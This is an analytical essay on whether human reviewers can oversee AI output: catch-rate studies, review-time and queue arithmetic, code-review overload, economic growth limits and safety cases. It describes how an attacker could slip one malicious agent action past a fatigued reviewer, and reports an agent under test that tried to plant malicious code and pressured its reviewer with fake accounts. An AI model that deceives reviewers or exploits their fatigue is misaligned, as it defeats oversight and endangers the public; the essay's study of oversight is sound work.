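The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores the risk in each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

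Some of the tool's data was wrong, often because the software returned a zero where a record existed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label but 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they rejected 43% of the mistaken labels and fewer than 34% of the correct ones.

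The workers were better at spotting danger that the tool had missed. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, and 15% of the rest. The workers seem to have picked out families who needed help.

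The workers did use the tool, although ignoring it would have produced much the same pattern. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have marked mandatory, and afterwards 71%. They still departed from the score when other information contradicted it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some reasons for this. Workers heard the call itself and could open the county's records, which held the correct data even when the score did not reflect it. They had time to look, and they had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The study was also retrospective, many of the errors were small, and even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction about a child.

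Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county, covering 4,681 referrals. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. The teams could consult a risk score for a randomly selected group of families. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

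The teams used more than the scores to decide which families to investigate. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score drew their attention to things it did not measure, such as a recent change in the household. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate relies on modelling because, for legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include a third group in which the algorithm alone made the decisions. The trial gives no catch rate, but it measured harm to children directly, unlike most studies of oversight.

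Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no general automation bias in a series of experiments on public-sector decisions. Participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform well or poorly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The result also held in a sample of civil servants. In one experiment, members of the public were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

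This is good evidence that people don't defer to an algorithm more than to an expert, at least for that kind of decision. It is weaker evidence that human review works, because people could defer to both equally and miss the mistakes of both. The Greek experiment made a similar comparison and found extra deference to the AI, but only for harsh scores. Together, the two studies suggest that automation bias depends on what the machine recommends.

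Frequent overrides do not prove that review works. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In another study, some judges outperformed the algorithm. In sentencing, though, the defendant's race helped predict when judges would depart from the advice, and these departures led to longer sentences for Black defendants.

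Reviewers can also disregard good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) gave five cardiologists 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. An AI had identified all 100 severe cases. With its help, the cardiologists worked faster, agreed with one another more and referred more patients for further tests, but their rate of diagnosis did not improve.

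### Why the results differ

The catch rates from these studies are not strictly comparable because the tasks were so different, but they do show that how much reviewers catch depends a lot on their situation.

| Reviewers | Faulty proposals | Share they rejected | What they could check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers using a coding agent | One dangerous command among routine ones | 14% | The command and the work in front of them |
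| Radiologists | Wrong ratings for 12 of 40 mammograms | At least 20% to 46%, rising with experience | The mammogram |
| Doctors and medical students | Wrong labels for ten heart sounds in a row | 58%, where guessing gives 50% | The recording, shown with a picture of a different one |
| Child-welfare call workers | Mistaken "mandatory" labels | 43% | The phone call and the county's records |

The child-welfare workers had information that the tool lacked, so when the phone call contradicted the score, they had a specific reason to think the score was wrong. The heart-sound participants had only the recording, which they believed the AI had judged better than they could. This contrast fits a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but tended to outperform both where people were better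 than the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that research of this kind has given people too little opportunity to learn when to rely on the AI. Better information is also not enough by itself, since the Greek teachers had a checklist in front of them and still moved too little from the AI's score.

Expertise helps in some studies and not in others. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, while experience made no difference to the heart-sound results or to the screening of competition entries. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias had experts doing a task from their own work. Where studies with real experts and realistic tasks did find a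 bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, and the radiologists still did badly even though they were experts at a familiar task.

The survey's explanation is that many participants had no reason to care. Five of the nine studies used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who earn more by finishing quickly. Anthropic's testers may have had a similar attitude. In the two child-welfare studies, by contrast, participants' mistakes could leave a child in danger. Laboratory results may therefore understate how much people catch when the stakes are real. But real stakes for patients did not make Cigna's doctors open the files, so high stakes are not enough if the reviewer bears none of the consequences.

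The number of cases also matters, as does how often the right answer is no. Allegheny's workers investigated about 45% of the calls on which they had discretion, so they were used to deciding both ways. A person who has just approved 50 harmless commands isn't used to refusing, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, several people also discussed each family together, which may help keep any one of them from deciding out of habit. None of these studies varied the workload, the stakes and the information separately, so we don't yet know how much each contributes.

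The size of what people review may also explain part of the gap. A call worker judges a family's whole situation, and a programmer reading a plan can compare it with what they wanted. The danger of a single command often depends on facts that aren't on the screen, such as who owns the job it will delete. But reviewers of larger units can overlook one bad step among 15 good ones. To find out which effect is stronger, a vendor could plant the same dangerous step in plans and in single prompts, and compare how often people refuse it.

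## What real review costs in throughput

A child-welfare worker who opens the county's records before deciding gets through fewer cases in a day than one who only reads the score. The basic arithmetic is short:

decisions per day = reviewers × minutes each one works ÷ t

If 100 reviewers each spend 360 minutes a day on review and each proposal takes 30 minutes, the team can make 1,200 decisions a day, however fast the AI produces proposals. Naito writes the same limit as an inequality in which the number of outputs times the review time per output can't exceed the time available. Hiring, training and better tools all add capacity, but Naito expects AI output to grow faster.

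### One team at three speeds

How much the team gives up by reviewing faster depends on how the catch rate changes with review time. Suppose it follows the curve introduced earlier for the self-interested reviewer, d(t) = D(1 − e^(−t/τ)), with D = 0.9 and τ = 10 minutes. Even with unlimited time, reviewers would catch only 90% of faults. Suppose also that 1% of proposals are faulty and that nobody rejects a sound one. The curve is illustrative, and although its shape is plausible, the numbers don't come from an experiment.

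| Review time | Decisions per day | Faulty proposals | Share caught | Faults caught | Faults let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,200 | 12 | 86% | 10 | 2 |
| 3 minutes | 12,000 | 120 | 23% | 28 | 92 |
| 20 seconds | 108,000 | 1,080 | 3% | 32 | 1,048 |

Cutting the review time from half an hour to 20 seconds makes the team 90 times as fast and lets through about 600 times as many faults. At that speed, 0.97% of the approved decisions are faulty, compared with 1% if nobody reviewed them. The company would need 9,000 reviewers to make 108,000 decisions a day with half an hour on each.

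Judging the team by faults caught per day would be misleading, because that number rises from 10 to 32 as the reviews get worse. Reviewers find more in the first minute on a proposal than in the thirtieth, so they catch more faults in thirty quick reviews than in one long one. But each quick review also ends in a decision, nearly always an approval, so the faults they miss usually go through.

The curve probably overstates how much short reviews catch, since it assumes that a reviewer begins finding faults in the first second. If it took two minutes to open the file and work out what it was about, 20-second reviews would catch nothing. Catches would then peak at about 18 a day, with reviews of about eight minutes.

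A more accurate AI would make fast review less dangerous. If its error rate fell from 1% to 0.15%, the faulty share of the 20-second reviewers' approvals would be about the same as the half-hour reviewers' share is now. The 20-second reviewers would still approve about 160 faulty decisions a day, compared with 2 for the half-hour reviewers, because they approve so many more decisions. For small refunds, the share is probably the better guide, since each mistake costs little and each sound refund does some good. If a single fault could cause a disaster, the total matters more.

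The best real-world evidence that less time means weaker review comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. Afterwards they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. In the baggage-search experiments, by contrast, forcing people to answer more slowly did not help. One likely reason is that a patent examiner can use an extra hour to search for earlier inventions, while a baggage screener can only look longer at the same picture.

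Missed faults also take time to repair later. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of a team that reviews AI drafts, counts this repair time as part of the human time a task takes. Suppose each missed fault takes one of the same 100 people four hours to fix. The half-hour reviewers barely slow down, and still make almost 1,190 decisions a day. The 20-second reviewers drop from 108,000 to about 13,500, because they spend nearly nine-tenths of the day on repairs. Cutting review from half an hour to 20 seconds therefore multiplies throughput by about 11 instead of 90.

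Even so, saving repair time isn't enough to justify review in this example. A minute of review catches at most 0.0009 faults (1% of 0.09), so it saves the team time only if a missed fault takes more than about 18 hours to repair. The main reason to review carefully is the harm that faults do to other people, which isn't counted in the team's time.

### Queues

In practice a team can't run at its full capacity, because proposals don't arrive evenly. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save the hour for the rush at eleven. If proposals arrive at random, at an average of λ (lambda) per hour, and one reviewer can handle μ (mu) per hour, the average wait before a review begins is

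wait = ρ ÷ (μ − λ), where ρ = λ ÷ μ

ρ (rho) is the share of the reviewer's time that is in use. This is the one-reviewer case of a formula that *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies to requests that agents pass to people. The formula assumes that review times also vary at random.

A reviewer who spends half an hour on each proposal can handle two an hour. If 1.8 arrive per hour, ρ is 0.9 and the average wait is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5 hours. At 1.9 an hour, the average wait is 9.5 hours. At 1.98, it is 49.5 hours, which is more than eight working days of six hours each. At two an hour, the average wait grows without limit for as long as proposals keep arriving.

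The easiest way to reduce the wait is to shorten the reviews. If the reviewer who faces 1.8 proposals an hour spends 20 minutes on each instead of 30, μ rises to 3 and the average wait falls from 4.5 hours to 30 minutes. On the illustrative curve, the catch rate falls from 86% to 78%. People waiting for approval will notice the shorter queue that day, while the extra missed faults may take months to surface. If the volume then rises by half, the wait rises to three hours, and the reviewer can shorten the reviews again.

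Waits are much shorter when reviewers share one queue, because one of them is usually about to finish. With 100 reviewers at 90% load, the average wait would be under a minute, and even at 99% it would be under half an hour. But sharing a queue doesn't help once arrivals exceed capacity. If 12,000 proposals a day reached the team that spends half an hour on each, the backlog would grow by nine days' work every day.

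*SARC* considers review too slow if the wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action without mounting costs. Its listed remedies are to add reviewers, send them fewer kinds of action, block the action outright or refuse it by default. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. Beyond that load, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more people. Each of these remedies requires somebody to accept a visible drawback, whereas reviews can get shorter without anyone deciding that they should.

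### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic published a study of its own workforce in October 2026, after its staff had reorganised much of their work around AI agents. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck.

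The six-to-one ratio depends on how the hours are counted. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the agents' hours cover only sessions that employees directed and exclude waits longer than 30 minutes, while the employees' hours assume a 40-hour week for everyone. The agents' hours also include the work of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for itself, according to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. An employee who starts one agent can therefore add several agent-hours in an hour. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one.

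Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input. Without that waiting, they could have done at most five times as much active work in the same time.

If the 80% includes nights and weekends, much of it reflects only that people go home. An agent that finishes at six in the evening and gets its next instruction at nine the next morning has waited 15 hours. An idle agent is not in itself a loss, since it draws no salary and the computers it runs on can serve someone else. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Waiting is wasteful only if the delayed work is worth more than what the person was doing instead.

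The study's estimate of reading time is better evidence of a shortage of attention. Wilmers and colleagues worked out how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. Even for non-technical staff it would take about half the work week. Hochstein gives the weekly figures for several departments:

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output |
|---|---|
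| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. Nobody needs to read all of it, because much of what an agent writes along the way is irrelevant to whether the result is right. But this estimate is based on a reading speed of 250 words a minute, and checking a calculation or a piece of code against its sources takes much longer than reading it.

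Employees also have to work out which requests matter. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for a juice box as urgently as they would ask for help with a bleeding finger. Because the requests arrive without priorities, the reviewer has to consider each one just to rank them.

Many employees responded by doing more "meta-work", which means managing agents instead of doing the task, such as by writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing agents' work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. Park explains that an automatic classifier produced these figures from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so they are rough. They also measure a share of sessions, not of the working day. Some meta-work may save attention later, as when an agent sorts other agents' requests by importance,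 but setting it up takes attention too.

### Code review when AI writes the code

Programmers used approval gates long before AI agents existed. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before it merges into the shared code. Records of these reviews are the best evidence of what happens when the number of proposals grows faster than the number of reviewers.

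*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and they reached the target ten months later. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

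| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had tripled, the number of pull requests that drew a written comment still rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by bypassing human review, not by reviewing faster.

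The AI-written pull requests were about 56% longer than the others after controlling for author and month, so it is hard to see why colleagues would suddenly have had less to say about them. Still, some approvals without comment may have come from reviewers who read the change closely and found nothing to say.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and follow-up fixes stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Park reports a similar result from Anthropic, where staff deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code the same person had written by hand in the same month and part of the codebase.

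These results are a reason not to apply the worked example too literally to software. The example treats human review as the only protection, but code usually has to pass automatic tests too, and developers can often undo a bad change within minutes. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch, or human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead developers to reverse a change. He and colleagues could not test these explanations against one another, and any of them would make software a poor guide to decisions that nobody can undo.

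For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed another 2,590. Among those whose work experience predated AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder than before to keep up with reviews, and 22% found it easier. Pressure to review faster had risen for 42% and fallen for 13%. Reviews that were less thorough than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

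Only 9% of the invited developers gave usable survey answers. Developers with the worst backlogs may have been especially keen to complain, or too busy to reply. The answers are also developers' impressions of how their own work has changed. Still, they fit the company records that He and colleagues analysed.

AI seems to have increased the time a proper review needs, as well as the number of reviews. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 60% said oversized changes had become more common, and 13% said less common. Reviewers used to look less closely at the work of a colleague they trusted. Now they often can't tell how much of the code that colleague has read, and one interviewee felt obliged to check every change as if an intern had written it. In the capacity formula, reviewers therefore need a larger t to achieve a given catch rate, just as they are under pressure from the queue to reduce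 it.

Larger changes make the pressure worse. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises earlier research in which reviewers found fewer defects in large changes and inspected code hastily under time pressure. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 figures on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells engineering analytics. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but the average pull request was 154% larger and review took 91% longer. Much of the extra review time may have been waiting, but even if reviewers spent all of it reading, they spent about a quarter less time on each line.

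Most of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey had tried using AI to review code, and most thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used AI found it slightly harder to keep up, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it.

### When more requests make a system less safe

A review queue delays decisions, and sending people too many requests can also let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) makes this argument about guards, the programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. Turan compares a guard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second guard may be less safe, though most people would call it safer, because by the three-hundredth harmless request the person may be approving by habit and may approve the one action that matters.

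Turan listed 125 possible agent actions, weighted towards hard cases, and labelled each one as safe, needing approval or forbidden. The guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It allowed every action that scored below a chosen threshold and sent the others to a reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more requests.

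The reviewer was a formula. After ℓ requests, the probability of stopping a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action up to the 25th request, but only half of them by the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards. The guard allows dangerous actions itself if it sends the reviewer too few requests, and the tired reviewer approves them if it sends too many. Turan looked for the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

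| Requests before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was worse than using the best threshold in all three cases. The safest share of actions to send is still well over half, because the guard was poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. If the reviewer never tired, the guard would do best by sending almost everything, since Turan weighted allowing a forbidden action 50 times as heavily as making a needless request.

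An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with C at 25, when a cautious guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 this guard did no better than the cautious one.

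Turan measured the guard's scores on the 125 actions but only simulated the reviewer's fatigue. The decline in safety therefore follows from an assumption, as Turan acknowledges. Turan also had a language model play three reviewers, who agreed only moderately about which actions were risky (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This is weak evidence about how much people would disagree.

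Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect, which is too optimistic, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The testers did refuse less often later on, which is the kind of decline Turan assumed. But it is too pessimistic to have the reviewer never recover, since Mackworth's volunteers did as well after a break as they had at the start.

Sending reviewers more proposals can make a system less safe even if nobody tires. Suppose 12,000 proposals arrive in a day, of which 120 are faulty, and the 100 reviewers have 36,000 minutes between them. If they review every proposal for three minutes, 92 faults get through. If a guard sends them only the riskiest 1,200 proposals, which contain 100 of the faults, and allows the rest, they can spend half an hour on each and catch about 86 faults. About 34 then get through, including the 20 that the guard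 allowed.

That result depends on how well the guard sorts the proposals. On the illustrative curve, the tenth it rates riskiest has to contain at least 33 of the 120 faults for the selective team to catch more than the team that glances at everything. If the guard were no better than chance, that tenth would contain about 12 faults. The team would catch ten of them, and 110 faults would get through.

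## Whether an economy with a human in every loop can have both growth and safety

A company that falls behind on reviews can hire more reviewers, spend less time on each proposal or let the queue grow. An economy in which people must approve every important AI decision has the same options, except that it has no outside pool of people to hire from. Hence the argument that such an economy can't have both fast growth and real oversight:

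1. Every consequential output of an AI system needs a person's approval.
2. The total time that people can spend on review grows slowly.
3. If the review time per decision stays the same, output can therefore grow only slowly.
4. If people spend less time on each decision, output can grow quickly.
5. Safety arguments rely on approval to catch rare, grave faults, and hurried reviewers miss most of them.
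6. The same approvals therefore can't support both a forecast of fast growth and a claim of safety.

### The limit on growth

Steps 1 to 4 amount to a formula:

output = min(AI capacity, H ÷ t)

Output here means approved decisions per year. AI capacity is the number of decisions that AI systems could propose in that year, H is the total time people spend on review, and t is the review time for each decision. Whichever quantity is smaller sets output. When that is H ÷ t,

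growth of output ≈ growth of H + rate at which t falls

Suppose review hours grow by 1% a year. If each review always takes 30 minutes, output also grows by 1% a year, even if AI capacity doubles annually. If people instead cut reviews from 30 minutes to 20 seconds over ten years, an hour of review covers 90 times as many decisions by the end. At a steady rate, that is a 1.57-fold increase each year. With the extra review hours included, the number of decisions grows by about 58% a year and is roughly 99 times as high after a decade.

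No national economy has sustained anything like that, and shortening reviews couldn't sustain it for long. Six more years at the same pace would cut each review to about 1.3 seconds, close to the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged per claim. Eventually approval capacity would exceed AI capacity, and approvals would no longer be the constraint.

Economic output can grow faster than the number of decisions, because decisions can become more valuable. A doctor who approves a better drug does more good with the same signature. If the average decision gained 2% in value each year, output would grow by 3% instead of 1%. But reaching 58% annual growth this way would require decisions to become 90 times as valuable in a decade. A mistake in such a decision would usually do more harm and take longer to find.

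### Whether people have to remain the bottleneck

None of the well-known tool-AI proposals would require a human to review every decision. Exempting 99 decisions in 100 would raise the limit on output 100-fold, but the limit would still rise only as fast as review hours. Output growing at 58% a year would reach it in about ten years.

Step 2 is fairly safe for people in general, since working populations grow slowly. An economy can move people into review from other jobs, but this is a one-time gain. If review takes up 5% of all working time at the start, moving everyone into it multiplies review hours by 20. Output growing at 58% a year would use up that increase in six and a half years.

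The supply of skilled review may even shrink. In Catalini and colleagues' model, people gain experience from practical work or simulated practice, and it fades at a constant rate. The experience a workforce can maintain is therefore the time it spends practising divided by that rate. If automation cuts practice from 50% of people's time to 20%, experience eventually falls by 60%. The model treats the cost of verifying a task as inversely proportional to experience, so that cost rises to 2.5 times its original level.

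Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where firms used AI mainly to replace people's work, while jobs where it supported people's judgment held steady or grew. This evidence is about hiring, and it may take years to learn whether competent reviewers have become scarcer. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI-generated simulations to train people faster than apprenticeships did, which could make each hour of review more effective but wouldn't give each reviewer more time.

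The case for step 3 comes from the economics of automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. How much they do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below one, so total output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of some tasks.

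With σ at 0.5 and only two tasks, AI work A and human review R, their formula becomes

output = 1 ÷ (1/A + 1/R)

If A and R are both 100, output is 50. Raising A to 1,000 raises output to 91, and no amount of AI work can bring it above 100. A strict approval rule is the extreme case, with σ at zero, because computing cannot substitute for the required signature. The formula then becomes the min() above.

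Past economic growth appears to have depended heavily on moving tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. If US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have grown 87% less by 2023. These figures are preliminary and rest partly on an AI model's answers about which tasks firms had automated when.

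Their projections depend heavily on the last human tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), notes from a talk by the two economists, describes an "incomplete automation" scenario, in which some tasks stay human permanently and long-run growth slows. A law that permanently required human approval would make approval one of those tasks.

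Others expect the weak links to disappear sooner. The Bayesian Investor blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30%, compared with 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, and argues that a weak link stops mattering once a machine takes it over. Restrepo (2025) similarly concludes that once the economy has automated all its bottleneck work, output grows with computing power. Both could be right about what machines will be able to do. But as long as the law reserves approval for people, approval remains a bottleneck even if machines can do it better, and the rule then costs more in lost output.

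The table shows what would happen to review if such growth rates held for ten years under an approval rule. Reviews start at 30 minutes, review hours grow by 1% a year, and the AI's error rate stays constant. The catch rates come from the same illustrative curve as before.

| Output growth per year | Review time after ten years | Share of faults caught | Faults let through, compared with the start |
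|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 minutes | 86% | 1.1 times |
| 2.5% | 26 minutes | 83% | 1.5 times |
| 13% | 10 minutes | 56% | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.4 minutes | 19% | 77 times |
| 58% | 20 seconds | 3% | 670 times |

The conflict is therefore mild for an economy growing at ordinary rates and severe for one growing at the rates AI optimists expect. In the last row's scenario, developers would have to cut the AI's error rate 670-fold in ten years, or nearly halve it every year, to keep missed faults from rising. They might manage that, but the safety would then come from the AI's reliability, and human approval would add almost nothing.

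### Why competition wears review down

The formula doesn't require people to shorten their reviews, since they could accept slow growth instead. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will keep them from doing so. The essay predicts that agents, which act by themselves, will outcompete tools, which advise people, because agents are quicker and cheaper.

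Part of the argument is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Branwen's example is a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay. Faster software can at most double that system's speed.

The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves. If an AI needs 30 minutes for a job and its reviewer needs another 30, dropping the review halves the total time. Once the AI needs only one minute, dropping the review makes the job 31 times as fast, so a firm that had kept the review until then may drop it.

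Delay is a different problem from a shortage of reviewers' hours, because many reviews can run side by side. Branwen's trading example applies where being first matters, as in some markets and in combat. The limit in step 3 applies even if nobody is in a hurry.

Branwen also argues that people eventually stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, opponents' computers were increasingly winning by exploiting human mistakes, including misclicks. The example shows how quickly a person can go from helping to making the results worse, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. A reviewer of loans or drugs may know things about the applicant or the patient that the machine doesn't.

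The essay also argues that an AI able to choose which data to study or which experiment to run will learn more than one that must wait for people to choose. If so, keeping an AI as a tool makes it less capable as well as slower.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that labs make their systems act more independently because users want it and it makes business sense. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini similarly thinks calls to restrict AI to supporting human work are unlikely to hold up under competition.

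Branwen predicts competitive pressure to move to AI agents, but accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the move. Pharmacists still check prescriptions, although skipping the check would be quicker. A law that binds every competitor removes much of the advantage of skipping such checks. It is harder to stop firms from keeping the approval step but shortening the review, because a signature doesn't show how carefully someone reviewed the decision.

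Branwen quotes a distinction between tools and agents by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on philanthropy and AI, that explains why careless approval matters so much. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then displays the action and its likely effects to a person, while the agent carries it out. If the person always clicks "approve", the displayed action happens every time, as it would with an agent, except for the delay.

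The gap between the reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate, d − f, measures how far the software and its reviewer together still work as a tool. A developer who tells a regulator that a system "only makes recommendations" describes the software correctly but says little about what the software and its user will do together.

### What a safety case needs from a reviewer

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the case relies on human approval, it needs evidence that reviewers will catch the faults that matter, given the time and workload they will actually have. That evidence has to cover more than common mistakes, because people tend to miss what they rarely see.

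The required catch rate also depends on volume. Suppose an AI makes 10 million proposals a year and one in 100,000 would be disastrous. That is 100 disasters a year if nobody intervenes, so reviewers would have to catch 99% of them to let through no more than one a year on average. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to plant 299 such faults and see the reviewers catch every one. After ten years of 58% annual growth, there would be nearly 10,000 potential disasters a year, and reviewers would have to catch 99.99% of them.

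Nobody has shown human review to be anywhere near that good. In the experiments on catching a machine's mistakes, the doctors judging heart sounds rejected 58% of the wrong labels, and Anthropic's testers refused 14% of the dangerous commands. More careful review would catch more mistakes, but probably not enough to offset the growth in volume.

Approval is rarely the only safeguard, so its value depends on how many of the faults missed by the other safeguards it catches. If an automatic filter stops 90% of disasters and reviewers stop 90% of the rest, 1% get through. If the reviewers miss everything the filter misses, 10% get through and the reviewers have added nothing. Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that the classifier also missed.

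A safety case for a capable agent must also allow for the agent working to get its proposal approved. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent under test that tried to get malicious code into a public software project in July 2026. A human reviewer refused the code despite pressure from fake accounts the agent had created. So people can catch a rare and serious fault even when an AI is trying to deceive them.

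However, SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reported that a university student had warned the reviewer about the code. The student had no formal part in the approval, and a safety case can't rely on such a warning. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". One success is good evidence that an attentive reviewer is worth having, but it gives no catch rate and is only weak evidence that a reviewer would catch the next attempt after 500 routine approvals.

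Step 5 therefore holds for very short reviews. It is less certain for long ones, because few researchers have tested how well people catch rare, serious faults when they have plenty of time to look. Careful review might meet a modest safety target at a modest volume, but a 20-second glance seems unlikely to.

### A model in which verification is scarce

Catalini, Hui and Wu's model is the most detailed attempt to put these ideas into economics. It gives every task two costs:

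cost to automate = difficulty ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for a program that fails to run and years for an investment. Catalini and colleagues include the delay in the cost of verification because someone has to answer for the outcome in the meantime. An investment can therefore be expensive to verify even if an expert can read the proposal in an hour.

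Firms automate a task when that costs less than a worker's wage, and verify the work when checking costs less than they are willing to spend. Tasks that meet both conditions fall into the "Safe Industrial Zone". Those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into the "Runaway Risk Zone". As computing gets cheaper, agents can do more tasks, but human experience and time limit how many tasks people can verify.

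The verifiable share is the portion of agents' work that people can afford to check, and only this portion counts in production:

measurable labour = human hours + verifiable share × agent labour

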